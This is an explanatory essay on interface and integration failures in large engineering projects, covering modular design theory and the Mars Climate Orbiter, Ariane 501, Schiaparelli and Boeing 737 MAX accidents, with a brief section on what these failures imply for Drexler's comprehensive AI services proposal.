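# Interface and Integration Failures in Large Engineering Projects, and What They Imply for Systems of AI Services

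## What an interface is and how an interface agreement can fail

An interface is the boundary where two parts of a system exchange data, force, power or responsibility, together with whatever each part depends on in the other. Integration is joining separately built parts and making them work as one system. Both matter most in projects too large for a single team, such as airliners, spacecraft and government computer systems, and some of the best-documented failures in those projects happened where the parts met. The usual examples are NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999, and the first Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996. Typically, each team builds what it thought it was supposed to build, each part works when tested alone, and the problem appears only when the parts have to work together.

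### Why engineers divide projects

*On the criteria to be used in decomposing systems into modules* (Parnas, 1971) gives three reasons for dividing a large program: separate groups can work at the same time with little need to talk, engineers can change one part drastically without changing the others, and a reader can study the system one part at a time. Contracts and organization charts also help determine where the interfaces between parts fall, according to *Interface Management*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook. A subsystem is a part that one team or supplier designs and builds largely on its own.

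Dividing work among teams creates interfaces because it splits up knowledge. A programmer who stores a list in alphabetical order already knows the order when writing the code to search it. If one team stores the list and another searches it, the searching team has to be told the order, guess it or discover it.

How much each team has to learn about the others' work depends on how the system is divided. Parnas took a small program that produces an alphabetical index of lines of text and divided it in two ways. In the conventional division, the modules (his word for a part that one programmer or team takes on) worked directly on shared tables in memory, so changing how the lines were stored meant changing every module. In his alternative, only one module depended on the storage format and the rest called its functions, so the same change affected only that module. Both divisions could have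 produced identical running programs, but theیسecond required each team to know less about the others' work.

In another paper from 1971, which Colyer summarized in *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), Parnas observed that competitive pressure pushes large groups to divide the work before anyone has decided how the system should behave from the outside. They tend to divide it along familiar lines that match the existing organization.

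The number of possible interfaces grows much faster than the number of parts. If each part's team had to coordinate with every other team, n parts would give n(n − 1)/2 pairs of teams. Ten parts would give 45 pairs, and a hundred would give 4,950. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, used this count to explain why adding programmers can make a late project later.

Real designs use far fewer interfaces, because designers group together the parts that interact heavily. The economist Herbert Simon called this structure near decomposability in *The Architecture of Complexity*, meaning that links inside a component are generally stronger than links between components, which are weak but not negligible. Suppose an engineer sorts 100 parts into ten groups of ten, and each group deals with the others through one representative part. Even if every pair inside a group interacts, there are only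 450 pairs inside the groups and 45 between them, a tenth of the 4,950 possible pairs. Parnas, Clements and Weiss described a similar arrangement in *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, for their redesign of the flight software for the Navy's A-7E aircraft. They expected hundreds of modules and arranged them in a tree, so that an engineer would only have to check a short list at each branch.

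In *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004) studied the development of a large commercial aircraft engine. They argued that when engineers group parts into systems, the boundaries they draw also make it harder to notice the interfaces that cross them, some of which are discovered only during the design work.

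### What an interface agreement has to cover

*Interface Management for a NASA Flight Project using Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Vipavetz, Price and colleagues, 2016) defines an interface as a common boundary where two systems interact and sorts interfaces into functional, physical and environmental types. According to Sosa and colleagues, one engine component may constrain another's geometry or pass it forces, material, energy or signals. Some of these transfers are unwanted. For example, vibration can pass from the vanes of a low-pressure turbine to its blades, and the teams that design the two parts have to talk to each other to prevent it.

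*A Procedure for Designing Abstract Interfaces for Device Interface Modules*, by Britton, Parker and Parnas, defines a software interface as all the assumptions each programmer needs to make about the other program to show that his own is correct. This includes much more than the data format. An interface assumption is anything either side takes to be true of the other or of the surroundings, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

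Their worked example concerns the air data computer on the A-7, a sensor unit that measures barometric altitude, true airspeed and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound). Engineers at the Naval Research Laboratory were writing the agreement between the software module that handles this device and the programs that use its readings. Their early draft named each reading and its data type and included a failure indicator. It seemed simple and reasonable to them, but reviewers at the laboratory and at the Naval Weapons Center then found several gaps.

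| Matter to settle | Early draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Units and meaning | Altitude, as a distance, assuming a sea level pressure of 29.92 inches of mercury | Altitude, as a distance, based on a pressure that the calling program supplies (29.92 if it supplies none) |
| Valid range | Missing | Minimum, maximum and resolution, all fixed once engineers have generated the software |
| Timing | Programs must keep checking for a failure | The module signals as soon as a reading becomes invalid |
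| Behavior after a fault | No word on what value comes back | The last valid measurement, with a flag marking it invalid |
| Responsibility | Unclear which side corrects the raw readings | The module corrects known errors; the calling program provides the pressure |

None of these gaps would have produced a badly formatted number. Even with the final version, the program reading the altitude has to check the validity flag, or it could keep using a frozen value that looks normal. Britton and colleagues still considered the early draft a reasonable design and its errors typical of embedded software (software that runs inside a larger machine).

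### Four ways an agreement fails

An interface agreement can fail because people wrote it down but did not enforce it, one side relied on something nobody had stated, a stated assumption was false, or nobody was responsible for the whole system. One accident can involve several of these failures.

Enforcing an interface agreement takes resources, which is one reason enforcement lapses. The development versions of the A-7 software were to include code that checked whether other programs were using each device module correctly. The computer on the production aircraft had no room for these checks, so the engineers planned to test with them in place, then remove them and restore them only if a problem occurred in operation. Without the checks, the production software would not report a program that broke the documented rules of use.

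Unstated assumptions are harder to manage because the people who could fix them may not know they exist. A developer of Hadoop, a system for storing and processing data across many machines, gave an example in a comment under Colyer's article. Hadoop's file system happened to let several threads (simultaneous strands of one program) write safely to the same output stream, though the Java specification did not require this and nobody had promised it. The database HBase depended on this behavior and broke when the Hadoop developers released an encrypted version of the stream that handled threads differently. The developer added that the file system returned directory listings in sorted order, though nobody had decided that it should. The team usually learned what other people's code relied on when those people complained.

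A written assumption can still be false, but reviewers can catch the error. The A-7 engineers assumed explicitly that whenever a new model of a device was installed in an aircraft, a new version of the software would be installed with it. The design review showed that this conflicted with how the Navy worked. Navy policy was to keep a single version of the software in the fleet, but crews could not change the equipment on every aircraft at once, and they might temporarily replace a broken new device with an old one. The engineers therefore had to make some of the settings changeable while the software was running. The false assumption did no harm because people with the right knowledge reviewed the list of assumptions before the programmers had finished. Britton and colleagues recommended the procedure because it caught such errors, though they also wrote that nobody could judge its success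 until the A-7 software was complete and in maintenance.

An interface can also fail because nobody owns it, even when the teams on both sides are careful. On the engine project that Sosa and colleagues studied, each team was responsible for its own component. The researchers sought to explain why teams sometimes did not directly discuss a known interface, and why other teams talked when the design showed no interface between their components. They expected both mismatches to be more common across organizational and system boundaries, and they reported that some kinds of mismatch had led to major rework and affected customers. The usual remedy is a system integrator, a person or organization responsible for making the parts work together and with authority over them. Without an integrator, nobody is responsible for finding an interface that neither team has noticed.

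### How every part can pass while the whole fails

The difference between verification and validation explains a good deal about integration failures. Verification checks a part against its specification. NASA's *Product Verification* phrases this as "Was the end product realized right?" Validation checks the whole against its purpose under realistic conditions, and the corresponding question is "Was the right end product realized?" NASA's engineers apply both checks to single components and to complete systems. NASA's companion chapter describes system validation as confirming that the integrated product meets the expectations of the people it is for.

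Suppose the early draft of the air data agreement had gone into service. The sensor module returns the altitude calculated for a sea level pressure of 29.92 inches of mercury, as specified, and passes its test. Another team writes a display that shows the pilot whatever altitude it receives, labeled as height above sea level, and that passes too. At low altitude, a one-inch difference in pressure corresponds to roughly 1,000 feet, so on a day when the sea level pressure is 28.92 inches, the display reads about 1,000 feet too high. Both teams have met their specifications, but the agreement is missing a sentence about who corrects for the day's pressure.

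The same thing can happen even when every number is correct. Britton and colleagues mention that two navigation devices might share a data path because a hardware designer assumed the software would never need both at once. Each device would pass a test on its own, and so would any program that used only one of them.

An end-to-end test is meant to catch such cases. It runs the whole chain, from real input to final effect, with the real components where possible. According to NASA, its purpose is to show that the interfaces are compatible and that the whole system does what its designers intended. It can only catch problems that its scenarios trigger, so a test of the altitude display on a day of standard pressure would find nothing. It also can't be run until the parts exist. Brooks found that few of the projects he examined had planned to spend half their schedule on testing, but most did,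 and many were on time until system testing. By then the project is fully staffed and the delivery date is close, so interface problems appear when they are most expensive.

### Comprehensive AI services

These problems bear on comprehensive AI services, a proposal for building advanced AI that Drexler (2019) described in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the proposal, a large collection of AI services together supplies general capability, including the capability to develop new services, without a single generally intelligent agent at the center. An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task on request and can work in combination with others. Sotala (2020) describes the bounds as limited results from limited resources in limited time. Drexler's example is a translation system, which could draw on deep knowledge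 of history and engineering and still only turn one text into another. His workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), call the idea "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", meaning that it is mostly an account of how AI development already works and partly advice. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with one service that provides a model of the world, another that plans and a third that makes decisions, with the output of one serving as input to another. Each handover is an interface. If the planner's developers rely on the world model's forecasts in conditions that the world model's developers never considered, each service can meet its own specification while the collection gives bad results. One could take the engineering record as a reason to prefer a single unified agent,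 which plans and carries out a broad range of tasks itself, or as a reason to divide the work with more discipline.

The evidence bearing on that choice varies in strength. Accident investigators can trace one failure step by step, but they mostly see failures bad enough to investigate. Histories of late and over-budget programs cover more ordinary problems, but it is harder to tell how much of the delay came from the interfaces. Defect counts can show how common interface faults are, as long as the people sorting the defects agree on what counts as an interface fault. Engineering handbooks record what practitioners decided to do about the problem, which is weaker than evidence that it works. Formal theory proves only what follows from its stated assumptions. Cases in which one part is a trained model, and experiments in which several AI agents share a task, come closest to what Drexler proposed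 but have the shortest track record.

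## Accident investigations: Mars Climate Orbiter and Ariane 5

The agencies that lost Mars Climate Orbiter and the first Ariane 5 published detailed inquiries. Both accidents are popularly described as sound parts that did not fit together, which suits Ariane 5 fairly well but the orbiter less well, because one of the orbiter's ground programs broke a written specification.

### How the units error reached the navigators

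NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter on December 11, 1998, to study Martian weather and to relay signals from a second spacecraft, Mars Polar Lander. Lockheed Martin Astronautics, which had built the orbiter, monitored and commanded it from Denver. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California managed the mission and worked out where the spacecraft was. The Denver team sent the faulty data to JPL's navigators.

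The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. Sunlight pressing on the spacecraft slowly built up momentum in the wheels, so small thrusters had to fire occasionally to remove it. Each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off its path, so the navigators needed to know how strong each push had been. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the spacecraft sent data about the firing to the ground, where a program called SM_FORCES ("small forces") processed the data and wrote the result to a file. The navigation software then used the file to estimate the orbiter's path.

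The file recorded each push as an impulse, which is force multiplied by time. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote pound-force-seconds, and one pound of force is 4.45 newtons. If a firing delivered 10 pound-force-seconds, the real push was 44.5 newton-seconds, but the file contained the number 10 and the navigation software treated it as 10 newton-seconds. The calculation left out 34.5 newton-seconds, more than three quarters of the push. The number was in the right place and looked reasonable. The software on the spacecraft did the same kind of calculation correctly in metric units.

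Each error was small, but they added up over nine months. On September 15, 1999, the navigators made their last planned course correction, which was supposed to bring the orbiter to within 226 km of the Martian surface. Their estimates of its closest approach then began to fall.

| Figure | Closest approach to Mars |
|---|---|
| Plan at the last course correction | 226 km |
| Navigators' estimates during the following week | 150–170 km |
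| Estimate about an hour before the orbiter fired its main engine | As low as 110 km |
| Lowest altitude the orbiter could survive | 80 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss, with corrected thruster data | 57 km |

The orbiter fired its engine on September 23 to enter orbit. Its signal disappeared 49 seconds earlier than predicted and never returned. The spacecraft either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through it and went back into orbit around the Sun. Six days later, the team found the factor-of-4.45 error.

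Even the last estimate before the engine firing left 30 km to spare, which may have made the situation look uncomfortable but tolerable. The team discussed an emergency course correction to raise the orbiter's path, but they had not completed the analysis, tests or procedures for one, and the command sequence already running on the spacecraft left no time for it. A change of orbit might also have delayed the orbiter's work as a relay for the lander. NASA's investigators concluded that neither the spacecraft team nor the navigators fully understood how badly they needed the correction.

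### Why nobody found it in nine months

For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the files because of formatting errors and incorrect data about the spacecraft's orientation. Instead, Lockheed Martin e-mailed them when a firing was taking place, and they estimated its effect themselves. Usable files began to arrive in April 1999. Within a week, the navigators could see that the files understated the effect of the firings, but by then almost half of the flight was over.

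The error was also hard for the navigators to detect. They measured the orbiter's speed from the Doppler shift, the change in the frequency of its radio signal as it moved toward or away from Earth. Motion perpendicular to the line of sight produces no such shift, and most of the thrust was in that direction, so the tracking data showed only a small part of the thrusters' effect. The thrust was also mostly perpendicular to the flight path, and the accumulated error put the orbiter on a path closer to Mars than the navigators calculated.

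The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The orbiter had an asymmetrical solar array, so sunlight built up momentum in its wheels much faster than it had on Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with symmetrical arrays. Engineers had planned to turn the orbiter through 180 degrees every day to cancel the effect. They later decided this was unnecessary, and nobody explained the consequences to the navigators. The interface specification covered the format and units of the file, but not the navigators' assumption about how often the thrusters would fire.

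There was still enough evidence to find the problem. The navigators calculated the orbiter's path in three ways, using Doppler data, distance measurements or both, and the Doppler-only calculation consistently put the path closer to Mars than the other two did. They reported the discrepancies by e-mail instead of through the project's formal anomaly system, which would have tracked the problem until somebody resolved it. They also didn't learn until long after launch that the spacecraft was calculating the velocity change from each thruster firing and sending it to Earth. NASA's investigators thought that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the units error.

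The navigators' position in the project made all of this harder. A different team had handled navigation during development. The navigators who flew the mission joined shortly before launch and had not attended the main design reviews or taken part in tests of the ground software. They expected the orbiter to resemble Mars Global Surveyor, which they were flying at the same time. NASA (2000), a second report by the same investigators, adds that the project had no mission systems engineer during the flight to connect the spacecraft team with the people on the ground, so the operations project in effect had no system integrator. The investigators repeatedly asked "Who's in charge?" and got hesitant answers.

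Testing could have caught the error before launch. The investigators found no evidence of an adequate end-to-end test of the small-forces software, and they judged the checks on the ground interfaces incomplete or not rigorous enough. Engineers did check the program alone and the navigation calculations at system level, but NASA reports that both checks missed the error. Testers would have needed to compare the size of a push in the file with an independent figure, which the correct calculation on board the spacecraft could have supplied. A test that only confirmed that the navigation software could open the file and produce a path would not have exposed the error.

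The units mistake is officially the root cause of the loss partly because of how NASA defined the term. Under its draft rules for investigations, the root cause was the first action or omission in the chain of events that people could have controlled through policy, procedure or individual care. Senior officials put more weight on what happened afterwards. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999), Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, said that the problem "was not the error" but the failure of NASA's systems engineering and checks to detect it. His colleague Carl Pilcher told reporters that it was not a failure of Lockheed Martin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. Both men were criticizing their own agency, which makes their judgment more credible, and the investigators' findings mostly support it. The interface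 agreement was adequate on units, but the project did too little to make sure that people followed it.

### How a leftover program destroyed Ariane 501

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket made its first flight, numbered 501, on June 4, 1996. It began to break up about 39 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence started. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES set up an independent board, whose findings appear in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

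The failure began in the inertial reference system, a sensor unit with its own computer that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit sends these measurements to the main computer, which steers the rocket by swiveling its engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two units, one active and one on standby. Their design and software were practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

Before launch, an alignment program in each unit works out which way is down and which way is north, assuming that the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, engineers let this program keep running for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could then restart it without repeating an alignment that takes 45 minutes or more. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature,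 but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. As a result, the program kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when its results no longer meant anything.

One of those results was the horizontal bias, which indicated how precise the alignment was. Its value depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed. The program calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the start of ignition, the horizontal bias became too large for the integer, and the conversion caused a software error.

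The program did not handle that error. The specification required the unit to respond to any error by reporting a failure, storing a record of what had happened and shutting down its processor. The standby unit shut down first and the active unit about 0.05 seconds later, which left the main computer with no working unit to switch to.

The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data about its failure, and the main computer treated the data as flight measurements. These appeared to show that the rocket had turned off course. The computer swung the booster nozzles, and then the main engine's, to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the airflow, aerodynamic forces pulled the boosters off the main stage, and the self-destruct system went off as designed.

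Ariane 5 had two separate interface failures. The sensor unit could not cope with the rocket's planned flight path, and the main computer could not effectively tell a failure message from a measurement. Fixing the second problem alone would not have saved the flight, because the rocket would still have lost all information about its orientation. The board thought the decision to shut down the processor finally proved fatal, since the unit could have kept sending its best estimate. The overflow, which occurred in a program that was no longer doing anything useful, would then have been harmless.

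### Seven variables at risk

The engineers had analyzed every operation in the unit's software that could cause this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow during a conversion. They protected four of them.

The engineers protected only four of the seven variables because each check adds to the workload of the unit's computer, which the project had capped at 80%. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that each value was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, since the rocket's early flight path could not produce a value near the limit.

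The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables, and the project partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. Partners at several contractual levels helped decide which variables to protect. But the source code did not explain the decision, and the board thought the volume of documentation had hidden it from outside reviewers. Each partner could have known about the assumption behind the decision without noticing that it was false for Ariane 5.

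### Why the backup failed too

A second identical unit protects well against random faults. If each unit has a one in a thousand chance of breaking down during a flight, and the breakdowns are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. But overflows are not independent in two units that run the same software on nearly the same inputs. Both units will overflow at nearly the same time, so the chance of losing both is the chance that the flight triggers the fault.

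The board attributed the design to the Ariane program's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit at the first sign of trouble makes sense if a component has broken and a working backup is available, but on flight 501 the rule shut down two units that had no broken components.

In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996), a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, objected to the board's description of the rocket's redundancy as "considerable". He wrote that two identical units are the weakest form of redundancy and that adding more identical units would not have helped. With majority voting, 2f + 1 units can outvote f faulty ones, so three units can tolerate one that gives wrong answers. But if all three contain the same design fault, there may be no correct units to outvote the faulty ones. Le Lann concluded that engineers should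 either prove that the design has no such faults or use backups that differ in design.

Using different designs for the two inertial reference systems would have improved flight 501's chance of success. A second supplier might have stored the horizontal bias in a larger integer, or switched off the alignment program at lift-off. But it would have worked from the same requirements, which left out the Ariane 5 trajectory, so it could have made the same mistake.

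### What the tests left out

The supplier rigorously tested the inertial reference unit for environmental conditions, even beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and flight path. Engineers can't reproduce a rocket's acceleration on a test bench, but they could have fed simulated acceleration signals into the unit while a turntable reproduced the rotation. According to ESA and CNES, such a test would have exposed the fault. Nobody ran it, mainly because the unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory.

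The other opportunity came in closed-loop simulations of complete flights, in which the main computer's commands steered a simulated rocket and the rocket's simulated movement fed back into the computer. These tests used much of the real equipment, but software models replaced the two inertial reference units. Engineers did connect a real unit in some simpler tests, but those checked only the electrical connection and basic communication.

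The project had originally planned to include the real units and changed its mind in 1992. The engineers gave four reasons:

- The units should already count as fully qualified from their own tests.
- The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough to check the navigation software.
- Only a model could simulate the ways a unit might fail.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the test facility in steps of 6, which would have complicated the connection.

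The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought the engineers had lost sight of the test's purpose. A system test also has to show that the equipment suits its new use, and the project should have accepted less precision to show that. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the unit's software on a computer with the actual trajectory from flight 501. They already knew what to look for, but the original tests would not have needed to target the horizontal bias, because an ordinary Ariane 5 flight path was enough to trigger the fault.

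The board's fourteen recommendations included adding trajectory data to the specifications and testing complete systems with as much real equipment as possible. The inertial reference unit's specification did not mention the restrictions that came from how engineers had built it, and the board argued that having suppliers declare such restrictions "should be mandatory for every mission-critical device". Such a declaration describes a component's operating envelope, the range of inputs and conditions within which it is meant to work correctly. For the inertial reference unit, it could have given the highest horizontal velocity at which the alignment program could safely run. Flight planners could then have compared that figure with their trajectory without reading any code.

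Most of the information needed for such a declaration was available, because engineers had already identified the seven variables. But a declaration would have helped only if someone made the comparison, and the partners had agreed to keep the trajectory out of the unit's specification. The board seems to have recognized this, since it also asked for closer engineering cooperation among the partners, with clear authority and responsibility.

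### Were the parts built correctly?

In the Mars Climate Orbiter mission, the program SM_FORCES did not do what its interface specification required. NASA found that the program's developers needed more training in using the specification, and in its second report called their inexperience a key factor. A proper check of the program against its documentation would have found the fault without any test of the whole system. The navigation software handled its input as specified, and the spacecraft worked normally until it reached Mars.

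Ariane 5 is closer to the popular description. The board said the supplier of the inertial reference unit "was only following the specification given to it" when it made the processor stop after any error. The requirements did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory, so the unit did not violate them by failing on it. The board still attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software", because leaving the conversion unprotected was a design decision that turned out to be wrong.

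Le Lann rejected the word "software" in that conclusion. He blamed the failure on poor systems engineering, by which he meant the work of turning a customer's needs into complete specifications for each part and checking that the parts will do the job together. He found faults at three stages. Engineers had not established everything the rocket required of its computers, including that the alignment program should stop at lift-off. Their design relied on identical backups and unstated assumptions about how a unit would fail. They also had not calculated how much space the horizontal bias would need.

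Le Lann's best argument is a thought experiment in which the engineers build the conversion into a chip, with the same limited space for the result. The rocket would have failed in the same way, and the board would presumably have blamed a hardware design error. Le Lann thinks neither "software error" nor "hardware error" identifies the cause, because the required range depends on how fast the rocket flies, and a programmer can't work that out from an incomplete specification. He added that flight 501 would still have failed even if engineers had proved every module correct against its specification. Software researchers have debated whether a formal contract written into the code would have prevented the failure, but such a contract would have had to include the limit missing from the specification.

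Le Lann's account has weaknesses too. He was promoting proof-based systems engineering, and his group had developed a version of it. He claimed that such a method would in theory eliminate the integration phase, which assumes that engineers can state every relevant requirement in advance. He also wrote that the unit sent the horizontal bias to the main computer for steering, but the board identified it as an internal result of the alignment program. That undermines his suggestion that the main computer could have checked the value, though not his broader argument.

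The two accounts differ less in substance than Le Lann suggested. Several of the board's recommendations concern the trajectory, whole-system testing and the division of responsibility, although he complained that they dealt almost exclusively with software. Le Lann's label is probably better, because it would be odd to call the failure a programming error when the board showed in detail that people at several organizations had agreed to the assumption that failed.

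### Schiaparelli and the same lesson twenty years later

In October 2016, ESA's test lander Schiaparelli crashed while trying to land on Mars. The accident is a rough test of whether the lessons of Ariane 5 had lasted, because ESA was again the responsible agency and the failure again began when a motion sensor was exposed to conditions outside its range.

*EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the findings of the Schiaparelli inquiry, which Tolker-Nielsen chaired as ESA's inspector general. When Schiaparelli's parachute opened, the spacecraft swung more violently than its designers had expected. Its rotation exceeded the maximum rate the motion sensor could measure, and the sensor raised a flag. While the flag was set, the guidance software treated the spacecraft as rotating steadily at that maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth.

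The engineers believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, a rate that preflight simulations had shown to be possible, Schiaparelli would turn only about 2 degrees in that time. The flag lasted much longer, and the software's estimate of the spacecraft's orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, which is almost upside down.

The radar worked properly, but the software relied on the spacecraft's orientation to convert the radar readings into an altitude, multiplying the measured distance by the cosine of the spacecraft's angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of several kilometers to the ground became an altitude of several kilometers below it. The software had no check to reject a negative altitude.

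Schiaparelli's software detected that the radar and the motion sensor disagreed. Its designers had only considered that the radar might be wrong. Because the spacecraft could not land without radar, they had programmed the software to use the radar data anyway after five seconds. The software released the parachute and fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30 (ESA, *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*). The spacecraft then fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 540 km/h.

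The similarities to Ariane 5 go beyond the sensor. The main contractor had not specified the flag's duration to the supplier, though the figure was critical, and nobody had recorded it when the project accepted the sensor. After delivery, nobody tested how the sensor behaved beyond its range. A real sensor was on the test bench, but engineers used it only to check electrical connections and the direction of its signals, and left it out of the closed-loop tests. The simulations used a mathematical model that the main contractor had written without the supplier's involvement. Tolker-Nielsen recommended that suppliers write such models, or at least formally validate them.

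The kind of declaration the Ariane board wanted would have covered how the sensor behaved beyond its range, including how long the flag lasted. ESA's engineers had acted consistently with another of the board's recommendations by having the sensor keep sending data when it could no longer measure properly. This was useful only if the receiving software allowed for the data being wrong. The inquiry found that the flight software had "performed as expected", apart from a sign error that did not affect the outcome.

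The parachute model was also wrong. It left out rapid changes in the parachute's open area, which the inquiry concluded could alone explain the violent swinging. When JPL simulated the landing with its own, more detailed model, the rotation exceeded the sensor's range in many runs. Schiaparelli's engineers had therefore made mistakes at two different interfaces, misjudging both what the parachute would do to the spacecraft and how the sensor would respond. The project was also short of money and time. It had dropped its backup electronics during development, and the inquiry thought that pressure to meet the launch date had encouraged shortcuts in how the software handled failures.

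One crash can't show how often engineers forget such lessons, because missions that apply them successfully don't lead to an inquiry. But NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009) describes a similar case, in which many of the problems behind the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter also contributed to the 2005 failure of DART, a mission to demonstrate autonomous rendezvous in space. NASA had published its findings on the orbiter five years before DART failed.

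Schiaparelli came close to landing safely despite all this. If the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, Tolker-Nielsen wrote, the landing would probably have succeeded, and nobody would have discovered the other faults. Engineers would then have carried the same parachute model and missing checks into ESA's next Mars lander, whose design drew heavily on Schiaparelli's.

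## Accident investigations: the Boeing 737 MAX

Ariane 501 and Schiaparelli had no crew to step in when their software received bad sensor data. Boeing relied on the 737 MAX's two pilots to correct a system that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff, within five months of each other. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing all 157.

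### How MCAS worked

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), this arrangement tended to raise the nose further, toward a stall. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

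The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, took part in both inquiries. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS as delivered moved the stabilizer to push the nose down when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold that depended on speed. It moved the stabilizer back once the angle fell below the threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle was still above the threshold, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

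When the sensor works, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle of attack and MCAS stops. If the sensor is stuck on a high reading, the measured angle stays high whatever the aircraft does, so MCAS pushes the nose down again after each correction by the pilots. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the pilots did not fully reverse the last few movements. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees more than the right. After two activations, the crew apparently used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. After the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told crews to do this. But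 the aircraft was still badly out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. Recorder data suggest that the motor was reconnected about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down one last time.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A major failure had to be unlikely, and it could increase the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft. The rating was too low to require a second sensor, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It rested on four assumptions about the crew:

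- Pilots would readily recognize the movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by re-trimming.
- Trained crews would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

These four assumptions about pilots are interface assumptions, just as an assumption about a sensor's range is. With one sensor, the software was safe only if pilots responded as Boeing assumed. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they agreed with FAA guidance.

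Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer directly, as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing did not simulate a false sensor reading because, it told the NTSB, it wanted to study the response regardless of the cause. In a real MAX, a false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews therefore had to recognize the stabilizer problem among several other warnings that the test pilots did not get.

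The NTSB compared the two accident flights with the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, on which another crew had the same fault and landed safely. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely countered several activations before using the cutout switches, and the captain reconnected the motor once before turning it off for good.

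In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were wrong, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Notes from a meeting that month show that the engineers knew a bad reading would also trigger other systems, including the stick shaker. They judged MCAS "small in comparison" and decided against a redesign, apparently without considering that the other warnings might make MCAS harder to recognize.

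Boeing also had evidence that pilots could be slow to react. In a 2012 simulator test of a stabilizer failure during a tight turn, one pilot reacted in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Two pilots in one maneuver can't show how crews in general will react, but the result was a good reason to test more pilots. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and told the House committee that it could find no record of giving any of them to the FAA.

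### A stronger system with the same assumptions

The first version of MCAS for the MAX worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing did reassess the hazard after this change, with pilots trying the new version in a simulator, and kept the "major" rating. But the tests still left out the other alerts, and Boeing's engineers and test pilots judged repeated activations to be no worse than one. When investigators of the Lion Air crash tried MCAS in a simulator, two activations without correction made the column too heavy to move.

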